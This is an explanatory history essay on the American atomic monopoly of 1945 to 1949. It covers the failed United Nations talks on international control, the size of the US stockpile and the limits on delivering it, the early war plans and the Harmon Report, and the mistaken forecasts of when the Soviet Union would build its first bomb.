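# The US atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the failure to secure international control

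## The American monopoly and the two routes to a settlement

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and for four years no other country had one. This atomic monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In between, American officials tried to negotiate international control, which meant placing atomic energy under an international agency so that no state could make bombs. The talks, held mostly at the United Nations in 1946, failed. The United States could also use the monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. President Harry Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, although the bomb was a background factor in every dispute between the two countries.

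### What a bomb requires

An atomic bomb works by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and in the right conditions this chain reaction grows uncontrollably. The two materials that matter for weapons, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, are called fissile material.

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both very hard to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in any chemical process. Enriching uranium for a bomb means separating the two, typically until uranium-235 makes up 90 percent or more. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that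 the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. During the war, the Americans enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

The next step is designing the bomb, which popular histories dwell on but which is easier than making the fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb drove two pieces of enriched uranium together, and the Nagasaki bomb squeezed a sphere of plutonium from all sides at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) considered a blueprint for an early bomb to be within reach of most modern states, and noted that American college students had drawn plausible ones from unclassified information. A designer in 1945 had less information to work from, but spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, also suggests that design was the easier step. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that some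 80 percent of the roughly $1.9 billion spent by the end of 1945 went on plants for making fissile material, while 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Truman told the public on 6 August 1945 that construction had employed 125,000 people at its peak (Teaching American History, *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*).

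Wellerstein points out that physicists all over the world knew the basic science before Hiroshima. They lacked the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of enormous factories. The American lead therefore rested largely on ore and industrial plant, and how soon a rival could catch up depended on how fast it could find ore and build factories. This also shaped the schemes for international control, because an agency can own a mine or take over a factory but can do very little to control physics that universities teach.

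### The allies in August 1945

When the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies. They had beaten Germany in May, and Japan surrendered in mid-August. The Red Army stood in the middle of Europe, and the American and British armies were about to go home. Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, quotes Winston Churchill worrying earlier that year about what the position would be once the Western armies had melted away and Russia chose to keep two or three hundred divisions on active service.

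The United States alone had atomic bombs, though only nine by the end of 1946, while the Soviet Union had an army within marching distance of Western Europe. American officials saw the bomb as the counterweight to that army while their own forces demobilized. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* gives this as the reason they refused to surrender the bomb without controls they considered adequate.

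Truman had been president only since April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. His Secretary of State, James Byrnes, did most of the negotiating that year and preferred to work alone, excluding even much of his own department. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, retired that September after urging a direct approach to Moscow. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, opposed this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites his later statement that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had no doubt that Russia was the enemy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, favored atomic cooperation and chaired the committee behind the first full American plan. Truman then handed the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War and did not want merely to deliver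 other people's proposals.

Joseph Stalin made the decisions in Moscow. Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, faced Byrnes at the conferences of 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, answered Baruch in 1946. Historians know much less about what these men said to each other than about the arguments in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their account leans heavily on the American side for this reason, and the warning applies to nearly all writing about Soviet motives in these years.

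### The veto and the Atomic Energy Commission

The United Nations was new, and its founding states had designed it without the bomb in mind, since they signed the Charter in June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test. They gave the main responsibility for peace and security to a Security Council, on which five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had permanent seats and a veto.

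Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a non-procedural decision by voting against it, however many other members support it. Such a decision also needs a minimum number of votes in favor. The United Nations' *Voting System* gives the present minimum as nine out of fifteen; in 1946 it was seven out of eleven. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain. In August 1947 the Council's president described this as settled practice, and no member objected, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

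The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, where most members leaned towards the United States, so it mattered which body would supervise atomic energy. Byrnes went to Moscow in December 1945 to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviets had put the proposal last on a long agenda, then surprised him by agreeing to it on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Department of Energy calls this "no mere procedural difference", which seems right, since the change let the Soviets block anything they found objectionable.

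The General Assembly founded the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The UN General Assembly's record lists 47 states in favor, none against and four not voting. The Soviet delegate called the resolution the first important act of the joint effort to secure peace, according to New Zealand's official report in the National Library of New Zealand. Every state on the Security Council got a seat on the commission, and so did Canada, which had been a partner in the wartime atomic work.

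The commission's instructions, in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, asked for proposals on four things:

- exchanging basic scientific information for peaceful purposes
- controlling atomic energy so that states used it only peacefully
- eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments
- protecting states that complied, by inspection and other means, against those that cheated

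The work was to proceed in separate stages, with the success of each building confidence for the next, but the resolution left open which of the four tasks came first. Within five months, Baruch had read it for the United States as putting inspection before disarmament, and Gromyko had read it for the Soviet Union as the reverse.

The commission could only make recommendations, and no member had a veto within it. At the end of 1946 it approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch had won the vote, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that people at the time understood the abstentions as an effective veto.

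### Forcing terms, buying terms, waiting

A settlement here means a binding arrangement that fixes who may hold a weapon or technology and how others check compliance. The American plan of 1946 would have been one, because it put the dangerous mines and plants under an international agency and barred states from making bombs. A leading power can seek a settlement through threats or offers.

The vocabulary for threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who published *Arms and Influence* in 1966. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) sets out his terms. Deterrence means using a threat to keep another state from starting something. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948 to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary, though these aircraft could not carry them. Compellence means using threats or force to make another state do something,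 or stop something it is already doing. In the clearest case from the period, Moscow cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany on 24 June 1948 to press the Western powers to change their policy there.

Compellence is harder than deterrence because the threatened state has to act, usually in plain sight, whereas a deterred state merely stays where it is and can pretend that it never meant to move. Biddle cites a review of five studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who concluded that compellence works only about 35 percent of the time. That figure pools very different kinds of dispute, so it is little help in estimating the odds of any one threat against Stalin. Her more general point, that the outcome of coercion always depends on whether the threatened state decides to comply, is more useful here. International control required a great deal of compliance.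 Stalin would have had to open his mines, laboratories and factories to foreign inspectors for years, and although bombing could destroy those sites, it could not make him cooperate willingly.

The other route is inducement, winning a state's agreement by offering it something it values. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* summarizes Stimson's proposal to offer Russia a share in the peaceful development of atomic energy, together with an agreement limiting the bomb as an instrument of war.

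Stimson had earlier held the opposite view. On 21 July 1945, five days after the first test, he gave Truman a paper, since published by the State Department, on how the American "head-start" could help bring about political change inside Russia. He thought the United States should go slowly in sharing anything until Russians enjoyed the liberties their constitution promised. Seven weeks later, in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he still wanted that change but had concluded that using the bomb as a lever would not produce it.

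Either route can run into a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once circumstances or relative power change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war destroys things and there should always be some deal that both sides prefer. In a hypothetical example, two states dispute a prize worth 1, the leader would win a war with probability 0.8, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the leader and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the rival, so a peaceful split of 0.7 and 0.3 leaves both better off.

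If the rival then catches up, each side would win half the time, and fighting would be worth 0.4 to each. The rival, holding 0.3, would have a reason to break the deal. It may have promised not to, but no court or police force can hold states to their promises, and the leader can foresee this. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power produce this kind of breakdown, and a new country getting the bomb is about as large a shift as there is.

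A ban on bombs would prevent the shift if everyone kept to it, but each side would have to trust the other to comply. In June 1946 Gromyko proposed that states outlaw the bomb first and consider enforcement afterwards. Washington could not be sure that Moscow would ever accept serious checks once the American bombs were gone. The Soviets had a matching worry about Baruch's plan, under which they would open up to inspection early and the Americans would disarm late.

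A third course was to wait. The United States could keep its secrets, build more bombs and put off the question of terms. Waiting seemed to carry little risk as long as officials believed that a Soviet bomb was many years away, and it required no decision.

According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* examines why the United States did not use threats or preventive war (attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) to preserve its monopoly. That is only half of the puzzle, because the Americans also made an offer, which failed too. The United States could try to force a settlement, offer something in return for one, or wait. It did some of each, but after four years there was still no settlement. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the negotiations overdetermined, given the mistrust and clashing interests on both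 sides. If they are right, a better-drafted offer would not have saved the talks, though American leaders might still have used the time differently.

### Chronology

The dates come mainly from the timeline of Zaidi and Dafoe, with additions from Holloway, Avey and the Department of Energy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test at Alamogordo, New Mexico. |
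| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan announces its surrender on 15 August. |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin sets up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, and the Soviet bomb project becomes a crash program. |
| 11 September 1945 | Stimson urges Truman to approach Moscow. The same day the foreign ministers begin meeting in London, where Byrnes hopes in vain that the bomb will soften Molotov. |
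| 16–27 December 1945 | At Moscow, the foreign ministers agree to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. |
| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly founds the UNAEC. |
| 17 March 1946 | Acheson's committee sends Byrnes its plan for an international atomic authority, and Truman asks Baruch to lead the negotiation. |
| 14 and 19 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC. Five days later Gromyko presents a Soviet one. |
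| 31 December 1946 | The UNAEC sends the Security Council a report in favor of the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. |
| 24 June 1948 | The Soviet Union blockades Berlin by land. Truman sends B-29s to Europe in July. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. |

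## How strong the lead was: bombs, bombers and armies

To estimate how much force the atomic monopoly let them use, American officials had to know how many bombs existed, how fast crews could assemble them, how many would reach their targets, what damage they would do, and how far the Soviet army could advance in the meantime. Different offices in Washington worked on different parts of this estimate, and most of them did not know the number of bombs.

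Within weeks of Japan's surrender, the Army Air Forces estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to wage war. Major General Lauris Norstad, a senior staff officer, sent the estimate to Groves on 15 September 1945. It allotted 39 bombs to fifteen priority cities and another 20 to enemy bases and to choke points such as the Suez Canal. It assumed from wartime experience that losses, breakdowns, misses and duds would leave only 48 percent of the bombs effective. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gave a minimum of 123 bombs. With 66 cities on the list, the figure rose to 466, whereas the United States had two bombs at the end of that year. Groves answered in the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945) that both estimates were high, because he thought a city could stop functioning well short of total destruction.

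### The stockpile

The totals below come from Avey's *Tempting Fate*, which takes them from a 1994 estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The last column is the total yield divided by the number of bombs. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
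| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 |

Other counts differ from the table in places. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for only seven bombs, none of them assembled. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) gives barely fifty bombs in June 1948, which fits the table, and 292 by June 1950. Norris, Cochran and Arkin put the 1950 total at about 700, but they had only preliminary data. Battle used data that the government has since declassified, so the lower count is safer.

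The timing of the arsenal's growth matters more than these disagreements. The arsenal was tiny during the negotiations of 1946 and grew fastest in the last year of the monopoly. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested new designs in the Pacific, one of which yielded nearly twice as much energy as the Trinity bomb, according to Wellerstein (2025). The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bombs, then told Truman to expect more powerful and more numerous weapons. Truman answered, "Why, that's enough to wipe out a good part of the world."

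### From storage to target

The armed forces had bombers but did not hold the atomic bombs, because Truman had given custody of them to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947. In July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked him to transfer the bombs to the military, warning that divided control could cause confusion and delay in an emergency. Truman refused, telling the meeting, "This isn't a military weapon," according to the diary of the commission's chairman. An atomic attack would therefore have required a presidential order and a transfer of bombs from the commission to the military.

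In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, Avey reports, and in the middle of that year all the teams together could ready two a day. At that rate, 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. The bombs were in the United States, but the aircraft would have had to fly from overseas. Planners told Truman in September 1948 that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days. If those ten days were added to the assembly time, the last of the 50 bombs would have been ready about five weeks after the order.

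Many of the bombs would then have failed or missed. At Norstad's rate of 48 percent, 24 out of 50 would have been effective, or about one a day over the 25 days. He allowed 2.6 bombs for each priority city, so 24 would have been enough for nine cities. If Groves was right that fewer bombs would do, they might have been enough for twenty or so. This calculation is crude, but it gives a better idea of the usable force in mid-1948 than the monopoly alone does.

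Aircraft were nearly as scarce as bombs. Until mid-1948 only the B-29 could carry an atomic bomb, and only 30 to 35 B-29s had the necessary modifications, all of them in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. Battle counts just 22 in 1947. In early 1950 a military evaluation group expected the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, to lose a third of its aircraft in a night attack on the Soviet Union and half in a daylight attack. At those rates, the Americans would have lost 17 to 25 bombers in fifty sorties. Soviet defenses were probably weaker in 1948, but the Americans knew little about them and had no fighter with the range to escort the bombers.

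The B-29 could not reach Soviet targets from American soil, so crews would have needed airfields in places such as England, Egypt and Okinawa. The Cairo-Suez area had only one suitable runway longer than 7,000 feet, and planners rated Britain's few 6,000-foot runways inadequate for the B-29. Air Force leaders quietly acknowledged that missions to some targets would be one-way. The B-36, which could fly an Arctic route from the United States without refueling, began to arrive in June 1948, but in small numbers and with inexperienced crews.

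Even a bomber that got through might not have found its target. By 1947 the planners had listed some 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but the folders they gave the crews were out of date and often wrong, and some targets were impossible to locate. According to Battle, the United States had no agents inside the country before 1949. Intelligence officers relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet Union.

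General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in October 1948, ordered a simulated attack to test his crews. Over 303 bombing runs, the circular error probable was 10,100 feet, meaning that half the bombs would have landed at least that far, or nearly two miles, from the aiming point. Avey, citing the historian Edward Kaplan, notes that this was outside the effective radius of a Hiroshima-sized bomb.

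Some of this weakness resulted from Truman's decision to cap the defense budget for fiscal year 1950 at $15 billion, when the services had asked for $29 billion. He did so partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. Spare parts were so scarce that crews stripped stored B-29s to keep the others flying, and in 1949 only 44 percent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, doubted that unescorted bombers could deliver the bomb at all. He had a motive to say so, because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but the results of LeMay's test support his view.

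### The war plans

The planners assumed a much stronger force than the United States had. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their work from Pincher, a war plan they drafted between April and June 1946. Under Pincher, bombers would strike from Britain, Egypt and India while the Navy blockaded Soviet shipping and the country mobilized for an invasion. The planners hoped the atomic attack might make the invasion unnecessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, never formally approved Pincher, and Air Force general Frank Everest conceded there would not be enough planes for all the bases on its charts.

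In November 1947 the Joint Chiefs approved a plan, Broiler, which called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners expected to have at least 100 bombs in stock, but the United States had 13 that year.

Crankshaft followed in 1948 with much the same targets, including refineries, aircraft factories and command centers. The planners considered abandoning industrial targets for a massive attack on the Soviet people, to break their will. They drew back, saying they needed to understand better how killing civilians would affect a country's will to fight. In Europe, Pincher had the Western armies leaving the Continent, but the 1948 plans had them retreating in good order and trying to hold the Rhine.

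Gentile concludes that the officers saw the bomb mainly as a better means of winning another total war, with deterrence as a bonus. Moody's official Air Force history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), gives deterrence a larger place, but says the decision to build a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947. Neither describes a force designed for compellence. A president who wanted to extract a settlement from Stalin would have had to rely on a plan for destroying Soviet industry over several weeks.

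### The Harmon Report

By early 1949 the current plan was Trojan, and the stockpile had grown enough to make it at least conceivable. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, says the plan called for 133 bombs on 75 cities, while Battle gives 147 bombs on 70. In October 1948 Forrestal had asked what such an attack would achieve. The Joint Chiefs gave the question to six officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force under Lieutenant General H.R. Harmon, and they reported on 12 May 1949, less than four months before the Soviet test.

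*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) considered attacks on 70 cities. Censors removed the number of bombs from the released text. The committee was told to ignore the chances of delivery, so for its main findings it assumed that every bomb would arrive. On that assumption, the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties in cities with 28 million inhabitants. It would also cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, although the Soviets could repair some of the damage if no further attacks followed.

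The industrial figure is less reliable than it looks because the officers lacked up-to-date information on most Soviet plants. Instead, they estimated how much of the country's urban area the bombs would wreck and assumed that industry was distributed like the population. This gave a loss of 20 to 30 percent, which they adjusted for casualties and other indirect effects to reach the final range. They had better data on oil, and estimated at least a 70 percent chance of knocking out about three quarters of Soviet refining capacity and all production of high-octane aviation fuel.

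The committee concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people. Most citizens would see it as proof of what Soviet propaganda had told them about foreigners, and would fight harder. A minority might hope for liberation, but the Allies could exploit the crisis only if their armies and propagandists moved quickly. The Joint Chiefs agreed with the report in general but regarded its passages on morale as informed opinion on something nobody could evaluate firmly. That seems fair, since the committee had only interviews and psychological studies to go on.

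The bombing would not stop the Red Army either, which could advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would slow down only later, as fuel and equipment ran short. The officers still wanted the bomb used early in any war, because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly.

They also estimated the effects if some of the bombs did not arrive. Deaths would be about 3 million with full delivery, slightly above their headline figure, 1.5 million with half the bombs and 750,000 with a quarter. The share of Soviet urban area with at least superficial damage would fall from 35 percent to 18 and then 9. Norstad's old figure of 48 percent would put Trojan close to the half-delivery case.

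The planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations, but Harmon and colleagues reported that too little was known about these sites to assign any. There was also no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic program. In the spring of 1949, the United States could perhaps have wrecked a third of Soviet industry, but with no assurance that this would stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, which was a serious weakness in any argument for striking first.

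### Western Europe as a hostage

The Soviet Union would have answered an atomic attack with its army. Avey puts the Red Army of 1948 at an estimated 175 divisions, which could grow to 320 within thirty days of mobilization. About 30 to 35 of the 175 were in Eastern Europe, outside the Soviet Union. The United States had the equivalent of two divisions of combat troops on occupation duty in Germany, and the British estimated in March 1949 that all the Western forces could field about ten divisions against an attack. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a National Security Council policy paper. NSC 20/4 judged that the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other analysts thought it might take as little as two months.

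This left Western Europe exposed to Soviet retaliation. American bombers could burn Soviet cities, but they would need a month, and the Red Army would be moving west in the meantime. Trojan included no atomic targets outside the Soviet Union, so it offered no direct way to stop divisions that had already crossed into Germany or France. The United States would then have had to fight its way back onto the Continent, as in 1944, against an enemy who could draw on Western Europe's factories. A threat to bomb Moscow unless the Soviets opened their laboratories to inspectors would therefore also have put Paris and Brussels at risk.

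There are good reasons to think Soviet forces were weaker than this comparison implies. American intelligence judged that a Soviet mechanized division had two thirds of the combat power of its American counterpart, and a rifle division half. Most Soviet divisions were below full strength in peacetime, and some estimates ignored the difficulties the Red Army would have faced in a long advance. The Soviet Union also had no strategic air force or ocean-going navy. In 1949 the American economy was still two to three times as large as the Soviet economy. Few senior officials in Washington expected Stalin to start a war on purpose.

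Even after this discount, Western Europe was outnumbered. At half to two thirds of American strength, the 30 to 35 forward Soviet divisions would count as roughly 15 to 23, against about ten Western ones, and the Soviets had another 135 to 140 behind them. Avey concludes that the American overestimates were too small to change the basic picture. That seems right for the first months of a war, though in a long war the American economy would have counted for much more.

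Even a few bombs could matter more than the odds of delivering them suggest. A government deciding whether to risk war has to consider the worse outcomes as well as the likely one, and by the committee's figures even a quarter of Trojan would have killed 750,000 people. Soviet leaders took the danger seriously. On 30 June 1948, within a week of closing the land routes to Berlin and before any American B-29s had reached Britain, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft forces, chiefly for Moscow. But Stalin was fairly confident that the Americans would not attack without warning, in part because atomic bombs alone could not win them the war. The small arsenal gave him a strong reason to avoid war, but much less reason to give way in a dispute short of war.

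### Who knew the number

Few people in the American government or armed forces knew how many bombs there were. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He considered the question vital to democratic government. Many Americans believed the monopoly would deter or answer any Soviet attack, but Groves knew that the bombs were few and that the scientists who had assembled them were going back to civilian jobs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

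The secrecy damaged military planning too. According to Battle, the officers who planned the bombing campaign were uninformed about the weapons, including how many there were, until the end of 1947, which is why Broiler assumed 100 bombs. The Joint Intelligence Committee had no information on the timing, scale or effectiveness of atomic attacks, so its staff left them out when estimating how far Soviet offensives would get. Harmon and colleagues quote the committee's warning that it therefore could not assess what the bomb would do to the Soviet Union.

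Until 1948 the planners had no firm policy on whether the United States would use the bomb. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, complained about this in May of that year and asked who would give the order. In September another National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to the president and required the military to plan for atomic war in the meantime. Wellerstein suggests that Truman had left the matter open for three years because he did not want to think about using the bomb again.

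Moscow may have known more about American atomic strength than the Senate did. Avey cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who concludes that Soviet intelligence supplied accurate enough information about American strength, including the number of atomic bombs. Soviet agents also obtained secret American and British assessments that covered atomic war with the Soviet Union. It is unclear how much of this reached Stalin, and Avey relies largely on secondary works because few Soviet documents are available. If Mastny is right, secrecy gave Washington little room to bluff. Secrecy also kept most Americans, including members of Congress, from knowing how little force backed the monopoly while their government was negotiating over it.

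## How long the lead would last, and why the estimates failed

Few American officials knew how many bombs their country had, and none knew when the Soviet Union would have its first. The United States could enlarge its arsenal and negotiate later if the Soviets needed twenty years to catch up, but if they needed only four, the monopoly would be over by the time negotiations began.

The American lead lasted four years. Stalin ordered a crash program on 20 August 1945, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. A few Americans had guessed about right, but the government did not plan around their guess.

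### The forecasts

The earliest good forecast came from Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the war, and his colleague James Conant. In September 1944, ten months before the Trinity test, they concluded that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded Bush and Conant's proposal to Roosevelt. Groves insisted that the Soviets would need twenty years when the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials that Stimson formed in May 1945, discussed postwar policy on the bomb.

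*How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects forecasts by generals, scientists and politicians, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the CIA. The table combines these forecasts with the two above. Where a forecaster gave only a number of years, the third column counts from the date of the forecast. The last column shows how far each predicted date was from 29 August 1949, rounded.

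| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted first bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Groves | Mid-1945 | 1965 | 16 years too late |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1953–55 | 4 to 6 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
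| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Up to 4 years too late |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | At least 3 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least 3 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 (mid-1950 at the earliest) | 4 years too late |
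| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA and other agencies | July 1949 | Mid-1953 (mid-1950 at the earliest) | 4 years too late |

Within two months, Groves raised his estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb from about eight years to twenty, and in between he told the House of Representatives it would take five to twenty. Compton said he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, named no year but wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". At his security hearing six years later, he called this "a bad guess".

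Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Bush and Conant were exceptions, since hardly anyone knew more about the American project. They were also a little lucky. Four years was correct to within days when counted from the crash order, but they were counting from 1944, when the Soviet project was still small, so their forecast was a year or two early.

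Many of the others estimated five years. Gordin finds people giving that answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept moving later. They also meant different things by it. Some were thinking of a working reactor, others of a test or a stockpile. The agreement looked reassuring because nobody had to specify what would happen in five years.

The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Its analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953, then increasingly favored the later years. They also gave the question little study. Of the roughly 80 estimates that the responsible office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb, and the forecast of October 1946 was one paragraph long.

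### Soviet industry through American eyes

Groves asked the companies that had built his plants how well the Soviets could build their own. In May 1945 a senior official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, recalled putting up an ammonia plant in Moscow where the mechanics let the machinery "pound itself to death". He did not think the Soviets would live long enough to copy the American works, even with the blueprints (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*).

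Four executives spoke to the Interim Committee on 1 June. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even if they already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought a full electromagnetic plant to enrich uranium would take them three years if they had German help. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which forces uranium gas through very fine barriers, and thought the barrier alone would take five.

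The Americans had built all of these plants because they did not know which would work. A rival needed only one, so Rafferty's ten-year estimate had little bearing on the first Soviet bomb. Because the Soviets made that bomb from plutonium, the relevant estimate was Carpenter's, which gave a date of 1949 or 1950 when counted from the summer of 1945.

Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. The diffusion plant alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings. The Soviets tested a bomb fourteen months after the article appeared. Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job exactly as you did.

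Groves also added together the times for steps that a country in a hurry can take at the same time. In September 1945 he forecast that the Soviets would need three years to develop the science and another five, with a major effort, to solve the industrial problems, for a total of eight years, ending in 1953. If they built factories while the scientists were still working, they would need only the five years for the industrial problems and could finish in 1950. Groves had run the Manhattan Project this way, so he might have expected the Soviets to do the same.

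Gordin notes that the obstacles Groves had predicted, such as the ruined heavy industry and the shortage of uranium, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to deprive the civilian economy of resources for the project and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, so a forecast based on what the Soviet economy could comfortably spare was bound to be too long.

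Public debate suffered from the vaguer notion that there was a single "atomic secret", which the Soviets either had or lacked. Physicists tended to think the secret lay in the physics, which their Soviet colleagues could work out, while engineers tended to think it lay in the factories. In November 1947, nearly two years before the Soviets had a bomb, Molotov declared that the secret had "long ceased to be a secret". The most useful secret was probably that a bomb would work, which everyone learned on 6 August 1945. Steury considers that certainty an incalculable advantage for the Soviets.

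### Cornering the uranium

Groves had another reason for confidence, which he could not give in public. He had led an effort to control the world market in uranium ore through an Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust (Nuclear Museum, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). On 3 December 1945 he told the Secretary of War, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of current uranium output. Most of it came from the Belgian Congo.

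In the same letter, Groves admitted that complete control was impossible. A country that ignored costs could turn to large deposits of low-grade ore. The Trust group had only 35 percent of these deposits, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought that using such ore would not be possible for ten years or more. He also assumed that the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

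Groves's minimum of 100 tons deserved more attention than the 97 percent share, because a rival needs only enough uranium to run a reactor and make some bombs. By June 1947 American analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains more than four times that minimum. State Department comments on the July 1949 estimate put the accumulated stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons and annual production at 570 to 850 tons. About four fifths of that production came from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and from Czechoslovakia. Buying up the Congo's ore could not stop the Soviets from using mines in countries the Red Army had reached in 1945.

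The uranium shortage still hurt the Soviet project. Steury reports that the Americans had ore with a uranium content of 50 percent or more, while the Soviets often worked with 1 or 2 percent. Gordin also thinks the Trust hampered the Soviet project significantly. The policy seems to have delayed the Soviets somewhat, and its managers then mistook this delay for safety.

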